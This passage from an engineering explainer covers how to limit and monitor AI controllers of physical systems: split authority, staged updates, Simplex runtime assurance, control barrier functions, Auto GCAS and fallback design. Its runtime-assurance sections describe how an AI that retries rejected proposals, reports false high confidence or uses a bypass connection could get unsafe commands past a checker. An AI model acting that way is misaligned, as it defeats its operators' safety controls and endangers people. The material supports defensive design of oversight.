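The redesigned MCAS on the MAX has similar limits. It compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The last limit is the strongest because it still helps if both sensors give the same wrong reading. A fault in the flight control computer could defeat this software limit, so Boeing also made the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other's stabilizer commands. The FAA required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend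 on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

### Google's data centre cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google limited the authority of an AI that directly controlled cooling at several data centres. The AI had previously only recommended actions, which operators found laborious to carry out. In the new system, an AI in the cloud read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded those in which it had low confidence. It then chose the actions that would use the least energy within limits set by the operators. The control system at the data centre checked each command against its own limits before carrying it out.

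The second check, at the data centre, matters most if the AI is compromised, because an attacker who controlled the cloud system could remove the limits there but would still face those at the data centre. Operators could also switch from AI control back to ordinary rules at any time.

Google gave up some savings by deliberately keeping the AI within a narrower range than it could have used. Even so, at launch cooling was 12 percent more efficient than it had been in the past, and nine months later it was about 30 percent more efficient. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

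Since then, AI control has spread to other buildings and to chemical plants such as the one at Yokkaichi. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google's cooling AI now operates across its data centres worldwide. The 40 percent energy saving it quotes dates from the advisory system of 2016, so it does not measure the benefit of giving the AI wider limits. Cooling computers is also a relatively safe place to start, because a mistake usually damages equipment or interrupts a service before it hurts anyone.

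### Dividing authority

Another way to limit an AI is to give some of the actuators to a different controller. If the AI commands the reactor's feed and heater while a separate PLC commands the cooling, the AI cannot add heat and cut the cooling at the same time. For each possible accident, the designer should list the combinations of commands that could cause it and make sure that no single controller can issue every command in any combination.

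Splitting control this way works only if the other controller's actuators are strong enough to counteract the first's. The 737 MAX's pilots controlled the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, but the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. Similarly, separate control of the cooling would not help if full cooling removed less heat than the feed and heater could add. It also would not help if copies of the same AI model ran both controllers, or if one password gave access to both.

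Splitting control also makes the process harder to run well. The feed controller may increase the feed rate just as the cooling controller reduces cooling to save water, and then each may overcorrect. Sharing readings and plans between the controllers reduces this problem, but a false message can then cause both to act wrongly.

Some commands are rare and dangerous enough to need approval from a second party. At the reactor, these could include raising a temperature limit, bypassing an alarm or loading a new program. The device that carries out the command should verify the approval itself, because a compromised AI could falsely report that an operator has agreed.

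An operator who sees only the AI's own summary is likely to repeat its mistakes, and one who receives 200 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. Approval should therefore cover one specific command, such as "raise the target to 165 °C for this batch", and not a general request to optimise. The AI's confidence in its own command cannot replace a second party because, as Or points out, a model can assign a high probability to a physically unsafe action. If several AI models are asked to approve a command, they may share the same errors.

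Commands that make the plant safer should need no approval. Requiring two signatures to open the feed may prevent an accident, but a controller should be able to close it without approval, because waiting for signatures could cause an accident.

Permissions can also expire. An AI might be allowed to exceed 150 °C for two hours during reactor cleaning, after which the PLC restores the normal limit by its own clock. People forget to withdraw permissions that have no expiry time. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021) describes a former employee of a Kansas water facility who tried and failed to threaten the safety of drinking water in March 2019, using a login that the facility had not cancelled when he resigned.

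Deciding when a controller's permission expires needs as much care as deciding whether to grant it. Permission to heat can expire safely, but a controller should not lose permission to cool during a thermal runaway.

### Fleets of small devices

A controller that runs many small devices can create dangers that a safety review of a single device would not find. Suppose a manufacturer can switch 100,000 household heat pumps on or off from one account, and each draws 3 kilowatts. The account controls 300 megawatts of demand, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. Switching all the heat pumps on at once could destabilise an electricity grid, and switching them all off on the coldest night of the year could endanger frail people in their homes.

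Designers can limit a fleet of heat pumps in much the same way as they limit a reactor. Each pump could have a separate circuit that keeps the house above a minimum temperature whatever the server commands. If each pump also waited a random time of up to 15 minutes before starting, the load would rise by about 20 megawatts a minute instead of 300 megawatts all at once. The manufacturer could also divide the fleet among several accounts, each of which could control only a few thousand homes.

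An update service can remove any of these limits that exist only in the devices' software. It can also spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The company had not released that type of update in stages, but began to do so afterwards.

In a staged update, the manufacturer updates a small group first, watches for problems and then moves on to larger groups. Suppose it updates 1,000 of the 100,000 heat pumps and sees no dangerous failures for a week. After 7,000 device-days without one, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one per 2,300 device-days. At that rate, the full fleet could still have about 43 dangerous failures a day. A first stage this small can catch common faults, but finding rare ones takes a larger group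 or a longer wait. A summer trial would also miss faults that appear only in frost.

Releasing updates in stages is less effective against attackers, who can write an update that behaves normally until every device has it. If one server chooses both the update and the schedule, an attacker who controls it can also skip the stages. The devices could instead require signatures from two people with separate keys, and refuse to install an update before a set date. That delay leaves devices exposed when the update fixes a weakness that attackers are already using, so the manufacturer needs a faster route for emergencies, preferably one that still requires both signatures.

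### When a limit blocks a rescue

A tight limit on a controller's authority can block an action that would have prevented an accident. Suppose a reactor's designers restrict how quickly the AI can open the cooling valve, because sudden changes in flow can damage the pipes. If the AI then detects the start of a runaway reaction before any other device does, the limit delays the cooling when it is most needed.

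Limiting only movements towards danger solves most of this problem. The AI could close the feed at any speed but would have to open it slowly. Where a fast protective action has its own risks, as with the cooling valve, the separate safety system can have the full authority that the AI lacks.

Some actions do not fit this arrangement because they are protective in one situation and dangerous in another. Opening a vent may keep the reactor from bursting, but at any other time it may release poisonous gas needlessly. Whether to block the AI from opening the vent depends on how often each case arises and how much harm it would do. If the AI would open the vent wrongly once in ten years, and only the AI could open it in time to prevent a burst once in a thousand years, then blocking the AI prevents a hundred releases for every burst it allows. The designer has to compare the harm from those hundred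 releases with the harm from one burst. The case for blocking weakens as the AI becomes more reliable, and it is weakest where no person or device can act in the AI's place.

A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the most dangerous state the plant can reach, so it is stricter than necessary the rest of the time. A program that checks each command against the current state could allow the AI more freedom, but the program's readings and calculations would then have to be right.

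## Can a checking program make an untrusted controller safe?

In runtime assurance, a checking program examines each of the AI's commands during operation and lets it through if the equipment will stay safe. Otherwise it changes the command or gives control to a simpler backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists uses in cars, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, who wrote it, think runtime assurance is becoming the dominant way to keep autonomous machines safe.

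The main attraction is that engineers can concentrate on verifying the checker and the backup, which may be much simpler than the AI. If this works, a plant can also retrain or replace its AI without proving the whole system safe again, even though a retrained model is a new controller with no track record.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. It has an unverified main controller, a trusted backup controller and a switch. The main controller normally runs the system because it performs better. The switch gives control to the backup when the main controller's next command could put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover it.

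The switch must act while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. A system can leave this region before it is damaged. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which nobody can stop in time. Suppose the reactor's backup shuts the feed, turns off the heater and opens the cooling fully. With a normal amount of unreacted material, the reactor can recover from 95 °C but not from 105 °C.

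### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres a second, and its backup controller simply brakes. The brakes begin to act 0.2 seconds after the command and then slow the robot by 2 metres a second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres

The checker runs ten times a second, and the robot is now 1.5 metres from the wall. It can still stop in time, so a checker that looks only at the present state would let it continue. By the next check, the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall and needs 1.4 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even though the previous check found it safe.

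The checker must instead work out where the robot will be after carrying out the command, and approve it only if the robot could still stop from there. At a steady 2 metres a second, the robot needs a gap of at least 1.6 metres. If the AI commands it to accelerate by 2 metres a second every second, the robot will cover 0.21 metres during the next step, reach 2.2 metres a second and then need 1.65 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 1.86 metres. With a gap of 1.7 metres, the checker would allow the robot to keep its speed but not to accelerate.

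Few machines have such a simple formula. For the others, engineers can calculate a recoverable region in advance, or the checker can simulate the backup's response before approving each command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, regions calculated in advance are quick to use but often much smaller than the true region, so the checker intervenes unnecessarily. Simulation works better for complex machines and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

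### Checking the backup's plan

The original Simplex design needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, which can be as hard as proving the AI safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by having the checker examine a new plan each time the AI proposes a command. The plan starts with the AI's command, and the backup adds further commands meant to bring the system to a condition in which it can stay safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. The checker simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and carries out the AI's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

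Mehmood and colleagues prove that the checker keeps the system safe even if both the AI and the backup are faulty. The system starts with a safe plan, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan, so there is always a safe plan to follow. They also prove that the AI keeps full control if it never proposes an unrecoverable command, and if the backup and the checker never miss a safe plan that exists. This second result matters because a checker that rejected everything would also keep the system safe, but it would never let the AI act.

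In one simulation, 12 robots crossed to the opposite side of a circle. The checker rejected the proposed plan ten times, but the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

A harder test used simulated F-16 fighter aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had designed that system mainly for two aircraft, and with three it let two pass within 175 feet of each other. A gap under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the checker and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest gap was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. The 15 aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. The checker also reduced unnecessary detours. In a test with four aircraft, the neural networks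 alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked system let them pass at 1,600 feet.

In these tests, the checker predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them, so the tests could not reveal errors in the model. The checker may also be too slow. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. If 15 aircraft take 15 times as long, the laptop can simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but the AI would rarely be in control. A real system would need faster computers or a simpler model.

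### Shielding

Shielding applies the same idea to systems with a limited number of states and commands. Engineers write the safety rules in formal logic, and a program works out in advance which commands are acceptable in each state. During operation, the shield blocks or replaces any other command. It can also protect equipment while an AI is learning by trial and error.

The heating network at Darmstadt might suit a shield because its AI has at most 81 possible commands. Engineers would still have to sort each temperature into bands, such as 60 to 65 °C, to get a finite number of states. Each added measurement multiplies that number, so ten measurements with 20 bands each give about ten trillion states.

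### Control barrier functions

Switching between two controllers can be abrupt. Passengers would dislike a car whose only correction was full braking, and repeated switching can wear out valves and motors. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. An engineer chooses a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The checker then requires

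dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. This means that h may fall quickly when the system is far from the edge, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge. If the AI's command meets the condition, the checker leaves it alone. Otherwise it chooses the command u that meets the condition and differs least from the AI's command:

minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

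For the reactor, take h = 90 − T and α(h) = 0.1h, with time in minutes. The temperature may then rise by at most 0.5 °C a minute at 85 °C, by at most 0.1 °C a minute at 89 °C and not at all at 90 °C. Suppose that at 85 °C the AI turns on the 100-kilowatt heater while cooling runs at normal flow. The reaction gives off 141 kilowatts and the cooling removes 110, so the contents would warm by about 0.8 °C a minute. The checker cuts the heater to about 52 kilowatts, which limits the rise to 0.5 °C a minute. At 89 °C, the checker must switch off the heater and also increase the cooling.

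The method works only if at least one available command always meets the condition. The reactor meets this requirement with a normal amount of unreacted material, since at 90 °C the reaction gives off 200 kilowatts and full cooling removes 360. For the robot, h is better defined as the distance to the wall minus the distance it needs to stop. The distance to the wall alone would be a poor choice because the brakes change the robot's speed first and its position only later. For complicated machines, finding a suitable function h is the hardest part.

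The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets people upload their own programs to control small robots over the internet. Its operators would struggle to verify each program, so they use barrier functions to adjust commands that would make the robots collide. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this suits the laboratory because the robots still do nearly what each user intended. The laboratory is also a convenient case because the robots' motion is simple enough for engineers to calculate the safe region in advance.

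### Retraining the AI and returning control

In early versions of Simplex, the backup stayed in control until someone switched the main controller back on. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrain the main controller, a neural network, while the backup is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, which the system simulates but does not carry out. The network receives a large penalty for each command that would have led to an unrecoverable state. It regains control when the system is well inside the recoverable region, or when a simulation predicts no further switch in the near future. Such a margin prevents rapid switching back and forth.

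The test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the backup took control 456 times, which allowed about 71,000 small updates to the network. In a separate test, the network drove the rover without a backup from 1,000 starting points, both before and after retraining. The number of runs that reached the point where the backup would have taken control fell from 100 to eight, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so these results are weaker evidence of how the rover would do elsewhere.

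A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The backup could only stop the insulin, because no controller can take back a dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately trained the first network poorly. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Another of their experiments compared two ways of training an AI to balance a pendulum while a checker screened its commands. In the first, the checker replaced each bad command and the AI learned only from the replacement. In the second, the AI received a penalty for its own bad proposal. In later tests, the AI proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs after the first kind of training and in none after the second. The result supports labelling each of the checker's interventions as a failure of the AI before retraining it on a plant's records.

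### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, was making a third call for him to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control. It rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

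Auto GCAS is a form of Simplex in which the untrusted main controller is the human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. If that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, it starts the recovery. The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Having a single manoeuvre makes the system easier to test and easier for pilots to trust.

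The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The system is still in use, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on F-16 components for it in March 2026. Israel's defence ministry has also signed a contract for a system that takes over an F-16 that is about to crash, even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

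Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's main combat command, reports that tests ending in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, they show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 fails. That failure rate is within the SIL 2 band for a function that acts only on demand. However, the count includes only recoveries that began, so it provides less evidence about how often the system fails to notice a danger.

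The designers gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or refuelling, and pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery should start less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Starting this late helps avoid false recoveries, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected.

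### When safety does not depend on the AI

A checker that is right 95 percent of the time about each command can still give poor protection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show why with an AI that proposes another command whenever the checker rejects one. Suppose that all the proposals are dangerous and that the checker wrongly admits each one with a probability of 5 percent. If its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one in k tries is

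1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a checker has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40 percent after 10 tries and 92 percent after 50. The AI does not have to be hostile for this to happen, because many planning programs routinely generate several options or try again after a rejection. The increase depends on how the checker's errors are related. If it approves either all of the unsafe proposals or none of them, the chance stays at 5 percent. In the worst case, where no two errors occur together, the chance is 50 percent after 10 tries and 100 percent after 20.

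Wan and colleagues' solution is for the checker to certify a whole set of commands before the AI chooses one. If x is the actual state of the equipment, A(x) is the set of commands that are safe in that state and leave the backup able to take over. The checker's certified set Â must satisfy

Â ⊆ A(x)

so the checker has made an error if even one command in its set is unsafe. Suppose the chance of such an error is 5 percent. The AI then has at most a 5 percent chance of getting an unsafe command through at that decision, however many options it considers. Wan and colleagues prove that this holds even for an AI that knows the true state of the equipment and all the checker's mistakes. They also prove the converse. Any guarantee of this kind that holds for every possible AI requires the whole set to be reliable, so testing commands one at a time is not enough unless the designer accounts for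 retries.

The guarantee also needs a no-bypass rule. The equipment carries out the AI's command if that command is in the certified set, and otherwise the backup takes over. The AI must have no other route to the actuators. A maintenance connection that let the AI open the reactor's feed valve directly would break the rule. So would a checker that skipped its calculation whenever the AI reported high confidence, because a faulty AI could report high confidence every time. The AI may suggest which commands to consider, as long as its suggestions can only shrink the certified set.

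Under these conditions, the total risk over a period of operation has a limit:

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range of states the checker accounts for. Each εₜ is the chance that the checker's calculation at step t certifies a command that is unsafe for some state in that range. η is the chance that the arguments engineers made in advance are wrong, for example because the backup cannot do what they expected. None of the three depends on which AI proposes the commands, so the limit still holds if someone replaces the AI during operation, even with a hostile one.

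Suppose Γ and η are each one in 10,000 for a year, and the checker's calculation has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step. An AI that makes a decision every three minutes makes 175,200 a year, so the εₜ terms add up to about 17.5 percent, far more than Γ and η. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation that uses no random sampling and that engineers can prove correct in advance. Each εₜ is then zero, and the limit falls to one in 5,000 a year.

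Designers can easily underestimate Γ. If the checker has 13 independent measurements and a 95 percent range for each, the chance that all 13 ranges contain their true values is 51 percent. The designer needs a range that covers all the measurements together for the whole period of operation.

Simplex, shielding and barrier functions can all meet the certified-set condition when the checker knows the exact state and has a correct model. The theorem extends the guarantee to uncertain states and to AIs that try many options. It is a mathematical result without experiments, and it assumes that engineers can already calculate which commands are safe. It also covers only one checker on the path to the actuators. If several checkers control different actuators, designers need a new analysis, because the commands one checker can safely allow may depend on what another allows.

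Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller. This is consistent with the theorem, because η has to hold for every possible AI, including one that takes the reactor to the edge of the safe region every few minutes. Years of operation with a cautious AI would provide little evidence that it does, because the backup would rarely have had to act.

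### Why poor observation forces a choice

Suppose the reactor's readings are the same whether it contains a normal amount of unreacted material or twice that amount. Adding feed is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. The checker has the same data in both cases, so it will allow the feed equally often in both. It can therefore prevent the dangerous feed only by also blocking the safe one.

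Wan and colleagues express this as

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the checker certifies something unsafe in the dangerous case, not the function α used for barriers. β is the probability that it withholds the useful command in the harmless case. δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.3 and the checker allows the feed 90 percent of the time in the harmless case, then β is 0.1 and α must be at least 0.6.

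A better checker cannot remove this limit, because the proof depends only on the readings. The plant could install a sensor that distinguishes the cases, or run only on commands that are safe in both. It could also make the dangerous case impossible by design, as the 20-kilogram feed tank does by keeping the dangerous amount from accumulating. A hardware limit can therefore make a checking program more useful, because the checker can safely ignore the case that the hardware rules out.

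### Wrong models and bad sensors

A guarantee about a model applies to the equipment only if the model matches the equipment closely enough. If the floor is wet and the robot's brakes slow it by only 1 metre a second every second, it needs 2.4 metres to stop instead of 1.4. If it starts braking 1.4 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 1.4 metres a second. The designer could always assume a wet floor, but then the robot would start braking a metre earlier than necessary when the floor is dry.

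The reactor's barrier function has the same weakness. With twice the normal amount of unreacted material, the reaction gives off 400 kilowatts at 90 °C, but full cooling removes only 360. No available command meets the condition, so the checker can't hold the reactor at that temperature as intended. A checker can allow for such errors by considering a range of possible models and states, but the wider the range, the fewer commands it can approve.

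Auto GCAS also needs accurate data. AFRL explains that it relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database. Faulty navigation data could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore checks for missing signals and implausible values, and does not begin a recovery if something it depends on has failed.

Switching off the checker is reasonable in an F-16 because the pilot is normally awake and capable, but at the reactor it would leave the untrusted AI in charge. If the reactor's checker loses its thermometer, it should give control to the backup, which must be able to work without that thermometer.

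### Late and needless interventions

Even with a perfect model, a checker can act too late if its computer is slow, a message is delayed or a valve sticks. Designers can include the longest expected delay in the calculation, as in the robot example, and set a time limit after which the backup takes over automatically. The checker should also run on its own computer so that it keeps running if the AI crashes or uses too much memory.

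Acting earlier reduces this risk but causes more needless interventions. How many are tolerable depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. A door that reopens needlessly only annoys people, so it can be designed to reopen very readily, but a needless recovery by Auto GCAS may ruin a fighter's mission.

An intervention milder than a full stop can help. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. The checker could slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft blocked the runway less often. To test the checker, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the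 afternoon, and the checker intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

### Hazards nobody wrote down

A checker enforces only the rules its designers wrote. If the reactor's checker limits only temperature, the AI can still overfill the vessel or open a vent and release poisonous gas. Auto GCAS protects pilots from hitting the ground but not from hitting other aircraft, so engineers developed a separate system for that.

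Adding rules can also create conflicts. A climb that avoids a mountain may take an aircraft towards another aircraft or into prohibited airspace. One approach is to deal with the most urgent danger first, which is simple but may break a less urgent rule. Another is to have a single checker look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every rule. The US Air Force's combined ground and air system does this, but according to Hobbs and colleagues this approach costs much more and takes longer to develop. Some hazards are hard to write as rules because they depend on what an object or instruction means rather than on a measurement.

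### The checker as a new single controller

A checker that can override the AI may cause an accident by itself. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show this danger, although MCAS, the software that pushed the planes' noses down, was not a runtime assurance system. Engineers should analyse the worst commands a checker and its backup could give, just as they do for the AI.

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and note that adding a second checker raises the same question about that one. The usual answer is to make the checker simple enough to verify. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. That depends on the task. It takes one line of arithmetic to check whether a robot can stop, but checking whether a camera has missed a child may take another image-recognition model, with many of the same weaknesses.

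The taxiing demonstration had three monitors as alternatives to the neural network, based on satellite positioning, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and used the estimate with the highest confidence. This reduced the dependence on any one sensor, but the program that chose between the monitors became critical. The engineers generated that program from a formal specification, with a proof that it followed the specification.

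Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would do the job or engineers can fully verify the main one. A checker adds cost, more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. At the reactor, a checker could let the AI work closer to 90 °C without frequent trips. But if it runs in the normal control system and shares the AI's thermometer and valves, the owner can claim little risk reduction from it. The separate temperature switch should therefore stay, because it can still shut the reactor down when the AI and the checker are both wrong.

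## What should happen when the AI fails?

Tripping the reactor means losing a batch, so its owner will want a milder response when a failure leaves time for one. That response must start early enough to work and must not create a new danger.

### Noticing the failure

A frozen computer is the easiest failure to detect. The AI's computer sends the PLC a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals, and the PLC treats the AI as failed when several messages in a row are missing. With one message a second and a limit of five missed messages, detection takes about five seconds. That is fast enough for the reactor, where the trip has a little over two minutes to act, but a robot moving at 2 metres a second would travel 10 metres in that time.

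If a small separate program sends the heartbeat messages, they will continue after the AI model has frozen. Designers can prevent this by making each message include a number that the model must calculate from the latest sensor readings. Even then, the heartbeat proves only that the model is running.

The PLC can also reject implausible output, such as a command to open a valve to 140 percent or a series of commands that would open, shut and reopen it within a second. This catches corrupted data and crude faults, but wrong commands often look normal and pass the check.

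The strongest test compares the AI's estimate of what is happening in the process with independent measurements. Suppose the reactor receives 72 kilograms of feed an hour. At 5 megajoules a kilogram, the reaction gives off 100 kilowatts if all the feed reacts promptly. The flow of cooling water and its rise in temperature show how much heat is leaving. If the heater is off, the temperature is steady and only 60 kilowatts are leaving, then 40 percent of the feed is not reacting, and about 29 kilograms of it accumulate every hour. These measurements reveal the accumulation even if the AI estimates that there is none.

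If the heat measurement can be wrong by 10 percent, such a test needs a threshold of at least 10 percent to avoid false alarms, so a real shortfall of 10 percent will go unnoticed. That shortfall adds about 7 kilograms of unreacted material an hour, or 72 kilograms in ten hours, enough to warm the contents by 36 °C if it all reacts at once. A running total can reveal a slow build-up, provided that the measurement errors tend to cancel out.

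### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The equipment is harmless at rest | Stopping removes something people need, such as cooling |
| Hold the last command | The signal drops out for a few seconds | The last command becomes dangerous as conditions change |
| Hand over to conventional automation | The old control still works and can handle the present state | The AI has taken the process somewhere the old control cannot manage |
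| Continue with reduced function | Slower or cooler operation is much safer | The failed part is also needed for reduced operation |
| Hand over to a person | There is time to understand the problem | The person is late, out of practice or overwhelmed |

A designer can use several of these in turn. When the reactor AI's heartbeat stops, the PLC might hold the last command for ten seconds in case the signal returns, then hand over to the PID loops at a lower feed rate. The temperature switch remains active throughout.

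Official guidance recommends handing over to PID control, and the Darmstadt network does this. But if an idle PID controller keeps adding up the gap between target and reading while the AI is in charge, the total can grow very large, and the controller's first command on taking over may suddenly open a valve fully. Engineers avoid this by making the controller follow the valve's actual position and adjust its total to match, so that its first command equals the AI's last one. As in Simplex, the handover must also happen while the backup can still recover the process.

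### Which equipment can simply stop?

Whether a machine should be fail-safe or fail-operational depends on what happens when it stops. Fail-safe equipment goes to a safe state when something fails, while fail-operational equipment keeps doing its job, at least for a while.

| Equipment | Effect of stopping at once | How long control must continue |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor belt | Removes the danger | Not at all |
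| Balancing robot | It falls over | A few seconds, to sit or kneel |
| Car on a motorway | It blocks a fast lane | Perhaps a minute, to reach the shoulder |
| The example reactor | Heat builds up if cooling stops too | About 50 minutes of cooling |
| Airliner | Impossible in flight | Hours, until it lands |

Fail-operational systems, which must keep working after a fault, cost more to build than systems that can stop safely. When two computers disagree, at least one is faulty, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A conveyor belt can stop whenever this happens, so two computers are enough. An airliner has to keep flying, so it needs a third computer to outvote the faulty one, or computers that reliably detect their own faults.

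For the reactor, only the cooling has to be fail-operational. Suppose someone cuts all the power at 80 °C, including the power to the cooling pump, and nothing else removes heat. The reaction gives off 100 kilowatts, so the contents begin to warm at 0.6 °C a minute, and the rate doubles with every ten degrees. If the warming starts at r degrees a minute and enough unreacted material remains, the time to runaway is roughly

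t = 10/(r·ln 2)

which gives 24 minutes. From 95 °C it would be under nine. If the feed and heater stop but cooling continues at full flow, the contents take about 50 minutes to fall from 80 °C to 40 °C. The pump's backup supply should therefore last well over an hour, or the plant could keep a tank of water above the reactor, which needs no pump.

The nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011 followed this pattern. The three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then disabled most of the backup power, cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

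### Emergency stops for balancing robots

A robot that stands on two legs or two wheels stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If its centre of mass is a metre above the ground and it is leaning by one degree when it loses power, it will be at 45 degrees about a second and a half later. People press an emergency stop when someone is in danger, and if the stop cuts power to the motors, the robot may fall on that person.

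The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 halts it but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For a balancing robot, category 1 is usually the better choice, because the robot can kneel under power before the motors switch off.

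A robot needs working motors, balance sensors and a program to coordinate them in order to kneel, so it may still fall if one of these is faulty. The designer can make a fall less likely by putting balance and kneeling in a simple controller, separate from the AI that plans the robot's tasks. A separate timer should cut the power, say, three seconds after someone presses the stop button, even if the robot hasn't finished kneeling. Otherwise, a faulty controller could keep the robot moving. Where a fall could still injure someone, people have to stay far enough away that the robot can't hit them as it falls.

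### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). She survived with serious injuries.

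The car's fallback after a minor collision was to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the impact for one from the side, so it tried to clear the road. That would have been right after a scraped door, but the car chose its fallback using the same perception system that had misidentified the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one.

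A control system should require stronger evidence for a fallback that moves heavy equipment than for one that keeps it still, particularly after contact with something it has not identified. This rule is easy to accept for a car on a city street at night, but the choice is much harder on a motorway, where other vehicles may hit a stationary car at full speed. To choose well, a designer would need good data on crashes caused by moving and crashes caused by staying still.

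### When a whole fleet stops

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, some of them on overpasses, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police started getting calls at 8:57 p.m. and said nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026), but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. The police blamed a "system failure", which doesn't specify whether a server, a network or the cars' own software was at fault. Gioino reports that China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles a few weeks later.

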